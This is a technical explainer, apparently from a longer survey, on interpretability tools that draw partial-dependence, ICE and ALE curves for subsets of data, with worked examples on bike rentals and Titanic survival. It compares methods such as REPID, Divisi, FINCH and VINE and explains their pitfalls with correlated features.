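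REPID then repeats the search inside each part, and the user decides when it should stop. One stopping rule requires each split to remove at least a set fraction of the disagreement that the previous split removed. In our example, a temperature split within the days off would remove another 5.3% of the original disagreement. With the fraction set to 0.2, the split would have to remove 18.9%, so REPID would stop. The user would then not see that the model predicts 200 more rentals on a warm afternoon off than on a cold one. Trying a lower fraction is worthwhile because a very successful first split can make REPID miss a useful second one.

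On the simulated data that gave VINE trouble, REPID found the two right features in the right order, and its splits removed 97.5% of the disagreement. On real data, in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, Herbinger and colleagues split the curve for age by sex, ticket class, fare and port of embarkation, which removed only 64%. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival fell steeply from infancy to somewhere between 20 and 30. For women in the upper classes or with expensive tickets, it stayed high at every age. More than a third of the disagreement remained, so these curves still describe many passengers loosely.

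REPID builds a separate set of subsets for each plotted feature. It might split the plot for hour by working day and the plot for temperature by time of day, so someone reading ten plots would have to keep ten sets of subsets in mind. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced a year later, can find one set for several features at once. The user gives it two lists, one of features whose curves they want to read and one of features it may split on. GADGET adds up $R$ over all the features in the first list and looks for the split that makes the sum smallest. REPID is the special case with one feature in the first list and all the others in the second.

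GADGET also works with other kinds of curve, including some that do not require impossible combinations of feature values. In a simulation much like Goldstein and colleagues', where one feature's effect reverses when another crosses zero, GADGET split the data at −0.003 and removed about 98% of the disagreement.

### Where splitting goes wrong

REPID and GADGET pick the best single split at each step, which can fail when two features matter only in combination. Suppose predicted rentals rise during the day on warm workdays and cold days off, and fall by the same amount on cold workdays and warm days off. Splitting by either temperature or working day leaves an even mix of rising and falling curves in both parts. Since neither split helps on its own, the search may stop without splitting the data, even though splitting by both features would separate the curves perfectly.

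Gradual interactions are also a problem. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) built a model of electricity use in which the effect of the hour changes smoothly with temperature. REPID's regions left much of the variation in the curves unexplained, because no threshold separates one kind of curve from another. Three of the four researchers had also created REPID, which makes the criticism more credible.

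Their alternative, SAILS, doesn't use subsets. It measures how steeply the prediction changes over short intervals of the plotted feature, then fits smooth curves showing how that steepness varies with each of the other features. It also classifies interactions by their form and uses simpler plots for the simpler ones. It is less reliable when features are strongly correlated or when three or more of them interact.

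Correlated features can also make the splits ambiguous. If the model uses temperature, a split by season may work nearly as well as a split by temperature, and small differences in the data can decide which one the user sees. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) argues that either split recovers the structure of the interaction but that the label may not be the only one possible, and says REPID has the same limitation. A subset labeled "winter" therefore doesn't establish that the model responds to the season itself.

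### Deciding which splits to keep

Running such a search on every feature produces many splits, many of which repeat the same finding. The 2026 version of Effector is designed to prune them. Like VINE's opening screen, it places each feature on a chart according to how much the feature affects the predictions and how much individual curves differ from its average curve. For the bike network, the hour of the day ranked highest on both measures. Besides the splits by working day and temperature described in the first section, Effector split working days by year, because the rental service grew between 2011 and 2012. The typical distance between individual curves and their average fell from 96 rentals to 55.

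Effector then checks how much each feature's splits add to the share of the network's behaviour that the plots reproduce. Splitting the hour added 18.7 percentage points. Splitting the curve for working day would have added 5.5 points by itself, but Effector rejected it as redundant because it added nothing once the hour was split, since both splits describe the same interaction. Effector accepted a split of temperature, which added another 1.1 points, and rejected the splits of humidity and wind speed because their gains were below its threshold of one point. A user can read two features in detail and leave the other nine as single curves.

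Few other packages offer anything similar. When Gkolemis and colleagues checked the documentation of nine Python libraries in July 2026, only one, the research package PyFD, could find subsets itself and compute a separate curve for each. DALEX could draw curves for user-defined groups. SHAP could find groups automatically, but only for bar charts of feature importance. REPID and GADGET were available only as research code in R. Gkolemis and colleagues were promoting their own package, but anyone can check these claims against the documentation.

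Other recent methods look for regions using something other than the shape of curves:

- *Regional Explanations* proposes clustering instances by how much the model's accuracy on them depends on each feature. As with SUBPLEX, the instances in a cluster may have little else in common.
- *GRANITE* divides the data in order to reduce disagreement between different explanation methods.
- *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) searches for pairs of regions, one of inputs and one of predictions, such that being in the input region is both enough for a prediction in the other region and needed for it.

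### Ranking the plots

A model with 80 features has 80 one-feature plots and 3,160 plots for pairs of features, before anyone selects a subset. In *Automated Dependence Plots*, Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019) objected that users had to pick out the interesting plots by hand, and proposed a method for selecting them automatically. *PDPilot* is more modest, and sorts the plots for the user to inspect.

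PDPilot runs in a Jupyter notebook and shows a grid of ICE plots. The user can sort them, for example by feature importance, and filter them by name, feature type or curve shape. Someone who expects house prices to rise with floor area could filter for falling curves and see whether floor area is among them.

PDPilot also clusters the lines within each plot. By default, according to its documentation, it makes between two and five clusters and compares the changes from one point to the next, much as VINE compares slopes. It differs from VINE in what a user can do with the clusters. In a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, for example, a user can click on one cluster of lines in the plot for basement area, and the lines for the same houses turn green in every other plot. Small histograms above each plot compare those houses with the whole dataset.

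Suppose the green houses are mostly new, large and in good condition. VINE's one-question tree could describe them by only one of those features, while a PDPilot user can see all three. But with dozens of histograms on several pages, it would be easy for the user to miss one or to settle on the first plausible difference. The order of the plots also matters, because a feature with little importance overall may still have a large effect on a few houses, and its plot could be on a page that the user never opens.

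### Searching for rules directly

Divisi searches for subsets defined by rules, such as "married, aged 45 to 65", whose members differ from everyone else on some measure. Each feature must have a limited set of values, so ages and incomes have to be grouped into bands beforehand.

Suppose we want to find where a model that predicts high incomes from census records, like the one in the What-If Tool example, makes the most errors. Divisi samples 100 rows. For each row, it scores all the single conditions that the row satisfies and keeps the best 50. It then tries adding a second condition that the row satisfies to each of these, keeps the best 50 pairs, and does the same with a third. It drops any rule that covers less than 1% of the data. The user can change all of these settings.

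This saves the most work on datasets with many features. With 2,000 two-valued features, there are more than 10 billion rules of up to three conditions. When Divisi ranks rules by a single measure, it scores at most about 200,000 of them per sampled row, or 20 million altogether. In Sivaraman and colleagues' timings, it was up to 100 times faster than an exhaustive search on a set of Yelp reviews with 2,000 features. On the census data, which has only 12 features, the two took about the same time.

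The price is that Divisi can find a subgroup only if it happens to sample one of its members. If a subgroup makes up a share $p$ of the data, the chance that $n$ sampled rows all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A sample of 100 rows has a 0.6% chance of missing a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data and a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 1%, regardless of the size of the dataset. Users who care about small groups can sample more rows, or sample only rows that the model got wrong. A subgroup with 1% of the people and three times the average error rate contains 3% of the errors, so a sample of 100 errors has about a 5% chance of missing it. Even then, the search may discard a condition that matters only in combination with others. REPID can fail in the same way.

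In Sivaraman and colleagues' example, the first result was married people with no capital gains or losses. The model was wrong about 25.3% of them, compared with 11.6% of people overall. They make up 38% of the data, so they account for about 83% of the model's errors. This result is useful for reducing the total number of errors, but the group is too broad to help much in finding their cause.

Users can change the weights to make Divisi favour subgroups with a high error rate, subgroups that contain a large share of all errors, subgroups of a certain size, or short rules. Divisi can also favour rules in which every condition contributes. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of married people, 12% of people without capital gains, and 25% of people in both groups. The score for the combination is 25 divided by 20, or 1.25. Any score above 1 means that the model does worse on the combination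 than on either condition alone.

Each measure has four possible weights, and changing a weight reorders the list immediately because Divisi has already computed the scores. Reordering doesn't start a new search, so the list may still lack a rule that is fairly good on every measure but outstanding on none.

Users can also edit the rules by clicking on a condition to remove it or choosing another value from a menu. They can find out in seconds whether "married" matters or whether widowed people have the same error rate. They can type in their own rules and compare them with the ones Divisi found.

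The rules in lists like this often overlap. For example, "married" and "husband" cover many of the same people, though they look like separate findings. Divisi therefore includes a map that shows people as bubbles, with similar people close together and the model's errors filled in. Each selected rule adds a coloured border to the bubbles it covers. Two rules that mark the same bubbles are largely duplicates, and filled bubbles without a border are errors that no selected rule covers.

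The user can draw a loop around those bubbles and run the search again, this time for rules that describe the people inside the loop. SUBPLEX users who selected dots this way had trouble saying who they had selected. Divisi's search suggests descriptions, but it's possible that none will fit well, because an area on the map need not correspond to any short rule.

### What the search leaves to the user

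None of these tools is fully automatic. Each needs some decisions from the user, and those decisions affect what it can find.

| Method | What the user decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VINE | Number of clusters | Subsets that take two conditions to describe |
| REPID and GADGET | Features to split on, when to stop | Gradual changes, features that matter only in combination |
| PDPilot | Which plots and clusters to examine, what a cluster has in common | Patterns in plots far down the ranking |
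| Divisi | Bands for numerical features, minimum size, weights | Small subgroups, differences in the shape of curves |

The curve-based methods also ignore constant differences between groups. Suppose a loan model lowers the score of every applicant over 60 by ten points, whatever their income. The curves for older and younger applicants then have the same shape. VINE's slopes are identical, and so are REPID's centred curves, so neither method has a basis for separating the two groups by age. A fairness auditor would want to know about the difference, and could find it quickly with an ordinary filter. Divisi could also find it if the user asked it to rank subgroups by average score.

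Some groups matter because of the law or because of what could happen to the people in them, and an algorithm that looks for unusual curves has no information about either. This is the main reason to keep choosing some subsets by hand, despite Britton's argument that a user's categories may not match the model's. Computed subsets are more useful for questions that nobody thought to ask, but they need checking, because a search through millions of rules will find some striking ones by chance.

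As a compromise, an auditor can use GADGET's second list to allow splits only on age, sex and race. GADGET will then find the thresholds and combinations at which the curves differ most, so the subsets will be defined in terms the auditor can use. But if the model distinguishes people by postcode, a split by race will capture the difference only to the extent that race and postcode are associated, and the auditor will see a weaker effect than the one in the model.

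## What does a curve drawn on a subset measure?

Suppose a tool draws a curve for winter days off, and predicted rentals rise with temperature. The model may be responding to the temperature itself, or to other weather conditions, since warm winter days may also be drier or less windy than cold ones. Some ways of calculating the curve separate these two explanations and others mix them, and users can't tell from the plot alone which kind of calculation the tool used.

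### Three calculations

Let $S$ be the subset and $j$ the feature on the horizontal axis. FINCH's curve at a value $v$ is the average prediction for the instances in $S$ that really have that value:

$$\mathrm{Real}_S(v) = \frac{1}{n_S(v)}\sum_{i \in S,\; x^{(i)}_j = v} \hat f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $n_S(v)$ is the number of those instances. For a continuous feature such as temperature, the average must cover a narrow range of values rather than a single value. We can call the curve of these averages the real-instance curve.

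A PDP restricted to the subset overwrites the feature in every row, as before, but uses only the $n_S$ rows in $S$:

$$\mathrm{PD}_S(v) = \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i \in S} \hat f\big(v,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a third calculation, accumulated local effects, or ALE. Cut the range of the feature into intervals with edges $b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_K$. For each instance, get one prediction with the feature moved to the lower edge of its own interval and one with the feature moved to the upper edge. The average difference shows how much the prediction changes across that interval. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve:

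$$\mathrm{ALE}_S(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_S(k)} \sum_{i \in S,\; x^{(i)}_j \in (b_{k-1},\, b_k]} \Big[\hat f\big(b_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big) - \hat f\big(b_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)\Big] - \text{constant}$$

The interval $k(v)$ contains $v$, and $n_S(k)$ is the number of instances in interval $k$. The constant centres the curve on zero, so only the curve's shape is meaningful, not its height. ALE also needs a feature with ordered values, so it doesn't suit features like port of embarkation.

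The three curves also differ in how much computation they need. For the hour of the day, a PDP takes 24 predictions per row and ALE takes two. The real-instance curve takes one, which the tool can reuse for every other feature and every subset. This helps when the tool redraws its curve at each click.

### The case for using only real instances

Kleinau and colleagues chose real instances mainly because a PDP can depend on impossible ones, such as a July day in winter. ALE changes each row only slightly, but they wanted to avoid even small changes, and they argue that datasets are now large enough to make altered rows unnecessary.

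Narrowing the data to a subset can make the problem worse for a PDP. If a user plots month for the whole dataset, the July point averages predictions for some impossible days and some ordinary summer ones. If the user selects winter first, every prediction behind the July point is for an impossible day. The real-instance curve has no July point, because no winter row falls in July.

Predictions for such rows can be badly wrong even when the model is good. Apley simulated 200 instances with two features that were always nearly equal, so no instance combined a high value of one with a low value of the other. The outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second, with some noise. Apley fitted a neural network to this data and repeated the simulation and fitting 50 times. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with an R² of around 0.97. The ALE curves were close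 to the true effects every time, but many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be of much use. A PDP includes predictions for combinations that were absent from the training data, and a good score on real data doesn't measure how accurate those predictions are. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns more broadly that shuffling or overwriting a feature can be highly misleading when the features depend on one another.

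Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed that a modeller can deliberately exploit this weakness to make a discriminatory model's PDP look neutral while keeping nearly all of its predictions for real people. They did this for the effect of age in French car insurance data and in COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida used to predict reoffending. The method doesn't require strong correlations. In simulated data where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, it preserved about 92% of the predictions for real instances.

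This matters because, under guidelines for US insurance regulators, companies that set prices with tree-based models are expected to supply plots of each feature's effect. The manipulation assumes that the regulator cannot inspect the code. Xin and colleagues advise checking how the features are correlated, plotting all the ICE curves along with the PDP, and never using a PDP to prove that a model is fair. In their COMPAS example, the full set of ICE curves looked suspicious, while a summary showing only the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less. A real-instance curve should be much harder to manipulate in this way, because it averages the predictions that the modeller wants to keep.

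### Correlated features

The cost of using real instances is that rows with different values of the plotted feature usually differ in other ways too. A small example shows how much this can matter. Let the model be

$$f = x + z$$

where $x$ and $z$ each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If we raise $x$ by 1 and leave $z$ alone, the prediction rises by exactly 1. But among real instances, those with $x$ higher by 1 also have $z$ higher by 0.8 on average. The real-instance curve over $x$ is therefore

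$$E[x + z \mid x] = x + 0.8x = 1.8x$$

The PDP combines each value of $x$ with all the values of $z$, which average zero, so its slope is 1. ALE also gives a slope of 1, because $z$ cancels out of every difference:

$$(b_k + z) - (b_{k-1} + z) = b_k - b_{k-1}$$

Now suppose the user narrows the subset to instances where $z$ is 1. The real-instance curve becomes $x + 1$, and its slope drops to 1. A looser condition, such as "$z$ above zero", lowers the slope only partway. That subset's curve isn't quite straight, but its best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.5.

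| Instances used | Real-instance slope | PDP slope | ALE slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| $z$ above zero | about 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $z$ fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this model, $x$ has the same effect everywhere. The slope falls from 1.8 to 1 because the first curve included part of the effect of $z$, and fixing $z$ at 1 removed it. A user who sees the drop might wrongly conclude that $x$ matters less when $z$ is 1.

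Refining removes the influence of only the features that the user fixes. Suppose the model also adds a third feature, $w$, which tracks $x$ in the same way as $z$ does and is related to $z$ only through $x$. The real-instance slope is then 2.6 before refining, 1.8 once the user fixes $z$, and 1 only once the user also fixes $w$. A user who stopped after fixing $z$ would see a slope nearly twice the effect of $x$, and couldn't tell from the curve that it was too steep. Hurley and colleagues' condvis2 avoids this problem for the features on display, because it fixes all of them.

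FINCH's loose matching adds little error in the two-feature example. The nearest 5% of rows have $z$ between about 0.9 and 1.1, which gives a slope of about 1.01. Matching on several features at once, or adding less similar rows to a small subset, would let the fixed features vary more.

A real-instance curve can slope even for a feature that has no effect. In *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2023) simulated an outcome that depended on only one feature, then added a second feature that had a correlation of about 0.72 with the first. The real-instance curve for the second feature rose steadily. In the insurance data that Xin and colleagues used, the driver's age and the age of the driving licence have a correlation of 0.92. A model that used only the licence's age would produce a clearly sloping real-instance curve for the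 driver's age.

In the bike data, the hour of the day is a fairly safe feature to plot. Nearly every day has records for all 24 hours, so the mix of seasons and working days is almost the same at 8 am as at 2 pm. But afternoons are warmer than nights, so if the model uses temperature, some of the afternoon peak in the real-instance curve will be due to warmth.

### FINCH's main and interaction effects

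When a user adds a feature in FINCH, the curve moves. An optional view divides that movement into a main effect, which shifts the whole curve up or down by the same amount, and an interaction effect, which is whatever movement remains. If $Z$ is the added feature,

$$\mathrm{Real}_{\text{new}}(v) = \mathrm{Real}_{\text{old}}(v) + a_Z + g(v)$$

The main effect $a_Z$ is the average prediction for all instances that match on the added feature alone, minus the model's overall mean. The interaction effect is $g(v)$. In the bike example, adding winter to the hour-of-day curve gives a negative main effect. The interaction effect lowers the curve further in the morning and raises it slightly in the evening. FINCH draws a blue dotted line where the curve would be with only the main effect added, and highlights the gap between that line and the actual curve.

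We can apply this to $f = x + z$, with $z$ fixed at 1. The overall mean is 0 and the old curve is $1.8x$. Instances with $z = 1$ have an average $x$ of 0.8, so their average prediction is 1.8, and this is the main effect. The new curve is $x + 1$, which leaves an interaction effect of

$$g(x) = (x + 1) - 1.8x - 1.8 = -0.8(x + 1)$$

But the model has no interaction because it only adds two numbers, so by the definition in the first section the answer should be zero everywhere.

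The error comes from double counting. For an instance with $x = 1$ and $z = 1$, the model predicts 2. The old curve is at 1.8, of which 0.8 is due to $z$. The main effect is also 1.8, of which 0.8 is due to $x$. These add up to 3.6, so the formula gives an "interaction" of −1.6 to bring the total back to 2. A user would read this as a sign that high values of $x$ and $z$ partly cancel. With a correlation of $\rho$ and $z$ fixed at $z_0$, the false interaction is $-\rho(x + z_0)$, which is zero everywhere only if the features are uncorrelated.

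This idealised derivation uses the formula that Kleinau and colleagues published, not output from the software. It assumes unlimited data and an exact match on $z$. In practice, the size of the error will depend on the features. It should be small for hour and season, because they are almost unrelated, but could be large for features such as temperature and month.

The same problem affects FINCH's ranking of features to add next, which relies on these interaction effects. A feature strongly correlated with the plotted one can rank near the top without interacting with it. This may be accidentally useful, because a user needs to hold correlated features fixed to isolate the plotted feature's effect, but the user will misunderstand why the curve changed.

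### Questions about the model and questions about the data

The real-instance curve is still correct, because instances in the example with $x$ higher by 1 do have predictions that are 1.8 higher on average. Herbinger (2023) argues in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning* that the choice of method depends on what the user wants to know. Methods like the PDP, which vary one feature independently of the others, suit questions about how the fitted model works, as in debugging or auditing, while methods that account for correlations between features suit questions about patterns in the data. When the features are independent, both kinds of method give the same answer.

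Kleinau and colleagues compared FINCH's curve for ticket class in the *Titanic* data with a PDP and found that the PDP was closer to a straight line. They suggest that first-class passengers were probably privileged in other ways that improved their chances of survival, and that FINCH's curve takes this into account, whereas Apley would call it omitted-variable bias. FINCH's curve is the right one for comparing predicted survival between the people who actually travelled in each class, but not for measuring how much the model relies on ticket class itself, unless we also fix the other features that vary with class.

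An auditor may need both kinds of curve. Suppose an insurer's model takes years of driving experience as an input, but not age. The PDP for age will correctly be flat, but the real-instance curve will show that younger drivers get different predictions from older ones. Either curve alone could mislead the auditor, and the difference between them is a reason to look for features that stand in for age.

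Neither curve necessarily shows what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world. Xin and colleagues note that a PDP can estimate a causal effect if the other features meet the back-door criterion. Roughly, the other features must account for the common causes of the plotted feature and the outcome, and none of the other features can be a result of the plotted feature. Selecting a subset doesn't guarantee that the features meet this criterion.

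ALE seems well suited to questions about the model when the effects of correlated features simply add up, because it separates those effects and avoids distant extrapolation. It can fail to separate them when the features interact. For example, if the model is $f = xz$, with the same correlation of 0.8, the PDP over $x$ is flat because positive and negative values of $z$ cancel, but the ALE curve is U-shaped. Instances with high $x$ mostly have positive $z$, so raising $x$ raises their predictions, while instances with low $x$ mostly have negative $z$, so raising $x$ lowers theirs.

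Apley thought it unclear which curve was more meaningful and called the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret either one without looking at the interaction. Subset tools are well suited to examining that interaction. Once the user has fixed every other feature that matters, all three calculations give the same slope. With $z$ fixed at 1, that slope is 1, and with $z$ fixed at −1, it is −1.

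### Splitting the data until the features are less correlated

Users can rarely hold every feature that matters constant without running out of data. Molnar and colleagues propose a compromise called conditional subgroups, in which they train a decision tree to predict the plotted feature from the other features, then draw an ordinary PDP within each of the tree's groups. If the tree works well, the plotted feature is nearly unrelated to the others within each group, so overwriting it creates few impossible instances. Each curve covers only the range of values found in its group.

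REPID and GADGET split the data by how the model behaves, while this method splits it only by how the features are related. The curves still show the model's response. In the simulation with an irrelevant second feature, all four subgroup curves were flat. Their different heights showed that instances with higher values of the second feature tended to have higher predictions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a survey that Molnar also worked on, describes subgroup curves as true to both the model and the data.

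Molnar and colleagues tried the method on the daily version of the bike data, using a random forest and at most four groups per feature. The ordinary PDP for temperature rose until about 25°C and then fell. The tree split the days by season, and split summer again at a humidity of about 67%. Higher temperatures made no difference to predicted rentals on humid summer days and slightly reduced them on dry ones.

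The plot for season changed more. The ordinary PDP showed predictions of about 4,500 rentals a day in spring, summer and autumn, and about 1,000 fewer in winter. When Molnar and colleagues separated the days by temperature, the differences between seasons were much larger, especially on cold days. Predictions were similar across seasons only at high temperatures.

They also measured how far the curves were from the model's predictions on six datasets. With up to four groups per feature, the average squared error on a dataset of wind measurements fell from about 44 for PDPs to about 26. On two of the other datasets there was no visible improvement. Several curves can naturally fit the predictions more closely than one, but the result is still encouraging because the method chose the groups without using the model.

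The method works less well when two features change together gradually. In our example, splitting the data at $z = 0$ only reduces the correlation between $x$ and $z$ from 0.8 to about 0.63 within each half. More splits would reduce it further, but Molnar and colleagues point out that some extrapolation would remain until each group held a single instance. They also consider eight curves too many for one plot. If the plotted feature depends on many others, the tree needs too many groups to be readable, and they recommend a different method.

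## What do subset views show that static plots leave out?

A subset tool is worth using only if it shows something a simpler plot doesn't. The usual alternatives are static plots, which the reader cannot filter, refine or recompute. Kleinau and colleagues compare FINCH with three static plots on the *Titanic* data, examining how ticket class, age and sex jointly affect the predicted survival of a 30-year-old woman. Their neural network classified only about 70% of passengers correctly, so the plots describe the model's predictions more reliably than they describe who actually survived.

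### One passenger in four static plots

FINCH's first curve, plotted against ticket class, shows that the model gives first-class passengers the best chance of survival. Adding the woman's age barely changes the curve, but adding her sex raises it considerably, most of all in first class.

A partial dependence plot (PDP) for ticket class also ranks first class highest, though its shape differs somewhat because the method overwrites feature values. But the plot is the same for every passenger, regardless of age or sex.

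A two-feature PDP overwrites two features at once. For features $j$ and $k$, it plots

$$\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(u, v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(u,\; v,\; x^{(i)}_{-jk}\big)$$

usually as a heatmap, with one feature on each axis and the average prediction as colour. A heatmap of class and age covers passengers of every age, while FINCH shows only those near 30. Kleinau and colleagues say the heatmap takes much longer to read, though they didn't time anyone. It also leaves out sex, which would need a second heatmap.

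Heatmaps are most useful when a pattern changes direction. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2022) modelled cervical cancer risk from the records of 858 patients. In their plot of age against number of pregnancies, many pregnancies went with a low predicted risk in middle age groups but a higher one among younger and older patients. A FINCH user would see this only after choosing a patient with many pregnancies. When one of the two features is categorical, Inglis and colleagues replace the heatmap with one line per category. Doing the same for the *Titanic* would give three lines plotted against age, which should be much easier to read than the heatmap FINCH was compared with.

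Kleinau and colleagues' case study doesn't include overlaid ICE curves, which can reflect interactions among any number of features. Each line describes one passenger, so the woman's own line shows exactly how the model responds when only her ticket class changes. But her line is hard to find in a plot of 1,047. Because so many lines are hard to tell apart, packages often draw only a sample. The package by Inglis and colleagues draws at most 30 lines by default, which would give any particular passenger about a 3% chance of appearing. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, a textbook chapter, plots the age curves of 25 *Titanic* passengers. Five curves at the top have a shape that the average curve doesn't show, but the plot doesn't identify the five people.

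### Why SHAP bars can hide an interaction

The remaining static plot is the SHAP bar chart, which divides a single prediction among the features. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains that the method starts from the model's average prediction, adds the passenger's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. The order can affect these amounts, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders or a sample of them. The bars add up to the difference between this passenger's prediction and the average.

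Survival rates for males on the *Titanic*, from *Break-down Plots for Interactions (iBreak-down Plots)*, show what can go missing:

| | Boys up to 16 | Men | All males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second class | 91.7% | 7.8% | 13.5% |
| Other | 31.9% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| All | 40.7% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

We can treat these rates as a model's predictions and explain the 91.7% for a boy in second class. If we account for class first, the prediction falls by 7 points, from 20.5% to 13.5%, and age then adds 78.2 points. If we account for age first, it adds 20.2 points and class then adds 51. The averages are +22 for class and +49.2 for age, which add up to the 71.2 points between this boy and the average male.

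Second class was good for boys' survival, but men in second class did worse than other men. (The 91.7% is 11 of only 12 boys.) A reader of those two bars would think that second class was good for survival overall, and a model with no interaction could produce exactly the same bars.

The SHAP chart for the 30-year-old woman has the same limitation. It can't show whether being a woman counted for more because she was in first class. It does show all her features at once, which FINCH's curves don't, and Kleinau and colleagues treat it as a sensible first step.

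Some static bar charts do show interactions. The break-down chapter describes a method that tests every pair of features and plots a strongly interacting pair as a single bar. Its example is an eight-year-old boy with a first-class ticket that cost 72. On its own, first class raised the average predicted probability of survival by 0.185 and the fare raised it by 0.143, but together they raised it by only 0.098. A fare of 72 was high for the ship as a whole but below the median for first class, so the pair indicates a cheap first-class ticket. A combined bar shows this more accurately than two separate ones, but it doesn't show the effect of other fares or classes.

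In the *Titanic* case, age made little difference, so the main finding concerns only class and sex. A static plot of survival by class, with separate lines for women and men, would probably have shown most of it.

### VINE's tests on three datasets

Britton tried to measure the advantage of subset curves instead of relying on examples. For the tests, Britton fitted a tree-based model to each of three datasets, which covered disease severity in 442 diabetes patients, house prices in 506 Boston census tracts, and hourly bike rentals.

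The first test checked whether VINE's short rules were meaningful. Britton randomly divided the rows into five groups and used the same kind of one-question decision tree to describe them. The descriptions were far less accurate than those of VINE's clusters, so VINE's rules were not just labels that the tree could have fitted equally well to any groups.

Another test compared VINE's rules with Friedman's H-statistic, an established measure of how strongly two features interact. It takes the two-feature PDP and subtracts the two separate PDPs:

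$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i}\left[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}\big(x^{(i)}_j, x^{(i)}_k\big) - \mathrm{PD}_j\big(x^{(i)}_j\big) - \mathrm{PD}_k\big(x^{(i)}_k\big)\right]^2}{\sum_{i}\mathrm{PD}_{jk}\big(x^{(i)}_j, x^{(i)}_k\big)^2}$$

All three are first centred on zero. $H$ is 0 if the two effects simply add up and 1 if the whole joint effect comes from the interaction. For each plotted feature, Britton took the three features with the highest $H$ and counted how often VINE's rules used one of them.

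| Dataset | Features | Expected by chance | Rules using one of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 11 | 27.3% | 65.7% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 23.1% | 64.2% |
| Diabetes | 10 | 30% | 60.5% |

The chance figure is three divided by the number of features. It's slightly too low if a rule can't use the plotted feature itself, but the correction, which gives 30%, 25% and 33.3%, hardly matters. The results come from one run and would vary a little in another.

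VINE detects many of the same interactions as the H-statistic, but more than a third of its rules used some other feature. Those rules aren't necessarily mistakes, because an interaction can be strong over a narrow range and weak on average. The agreement between the two methods isn't fully independent evidence, because both overwrite feature values and can both be wrong when features are correlated. Inglis and colleagues found high interaction scores among three features in a model of college enrolment, but judged them probably spurious because the features were highly correlated and the heatmaps showed no sign of an interaction.

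### The Information Ceiling

Britton's third test measures how well someone could predict the model's output using only the plots, with a program doing the reading. For each instance, the program finds the instance's value on each feature's plot, reads how far the curve is above or below the mean there, and adds the sum of these readings to the mean prediction. The score is the r² between the program's predictions and the model's.

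With PDPs, the program reads the single curve for each feature. With VINE, it reads the curve whose rule fits the instance. If two or more rules fit, it averages the readings from their curves, and if none fits, it uses the PDP. With ICE plots, it reads the instance's own curve.

In the invented rentals from the first section, suppose the only features are the hour (8 am or 2 pm) and whether it is a working day. The model predicts 100 rentals at 8 am on a day off, and its overall mean is 300. The PDP for the hour is 14 above the mean at 8 am and the PDP for working day is flat, so the program predicts 314. If the hour plot has a separate curve for days off, that curve is 200 below its mean at 8 am, and the program correctly predicts 100.

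VINE scored higher than PDPs on all three datasets, and higher than ICE plots on the bike and housing data. Gkolemis and colleagues later measured a gain of about 20 percentage points on bike rentals, which suggests how large the difference can be.

ICE plots lost to VINE, which is odd because VINE's curves are averages of ICE curves. Britton suspects that individual curves are unstable where they extrapolate and that averaging smooths this out. A simpler reason may be that adding up the readings from an instance's ICE curves counts the interaction twice. At 8 am on a day off, the instance's curve for the hour is 200 below its own mean. Its curve for working day goes from 400 on workdays to 100 on days off, with a mean of 314, so the second reading is −214. The program predicts 300 − 200 − 214 = −114 rentals, which is 214 too low, whereas the prediction from the PDPs was 214 too high. This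 explanation assumes that the program measures each curve from its own mean, and it wouldn't explain why ICE plots did so well on the diabetes data.

Before centring, each instance's curve in an ICE plot passes through the model's exact prediction at the instance's recorded value. A program that read that one height and added nothing would score a perfect 1, so the "ceiling" is a limit on one way of reading a plot.

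A high score doesn't mean that people learn more, either. The program reads every height exactly and never mixes up two lines, and Britton didn't expect anyone to match it. A designer could raise the score by adding curves until nobody could follow the plot. So Britton recommends using the measure alongside research on how people read charts. Comparing a person's score with the program's could then show how much of the available information the person missed.

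*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) develops that idea by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker doing the same experiment. It distinguishes between failing to get information from a chart and failing to use that information well. Programs can also help researchers decide what to test. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained programs to perform specific tasks using the content of different explanations. People then did significantly better with the explanations that had looked promising in the simulations. The Information Ceiling could serve as a similar filter, but it shouldn't replace the experiment.

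The score also doesn't measure interactivity, because printing VINE's curves and rules on paper wouldn't change it. VINE beat the PDP because it had more curves, and a static plot can have those too.

### A static plot with one curve per subset

An interactive tool is therefore more fairly compared with a static grid that gives each subset its own curve. Such grids are easy to make. *Partial-dependence Profiles* draws separate age curves for women and men on the *Titanic* by setting one option in the DALEX package. The women's predicted survival varies less with age than the men's. One of the experts who tried FINCH had already been plotting different subsets by hand.

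A static grid of plots could show all of FINCH's *Titanic* example. Two sexes and four age bands give eight curves, each with one point for each of the three ticket classes. The 24 points would average about 44 passengers each, though some would have far fewer.

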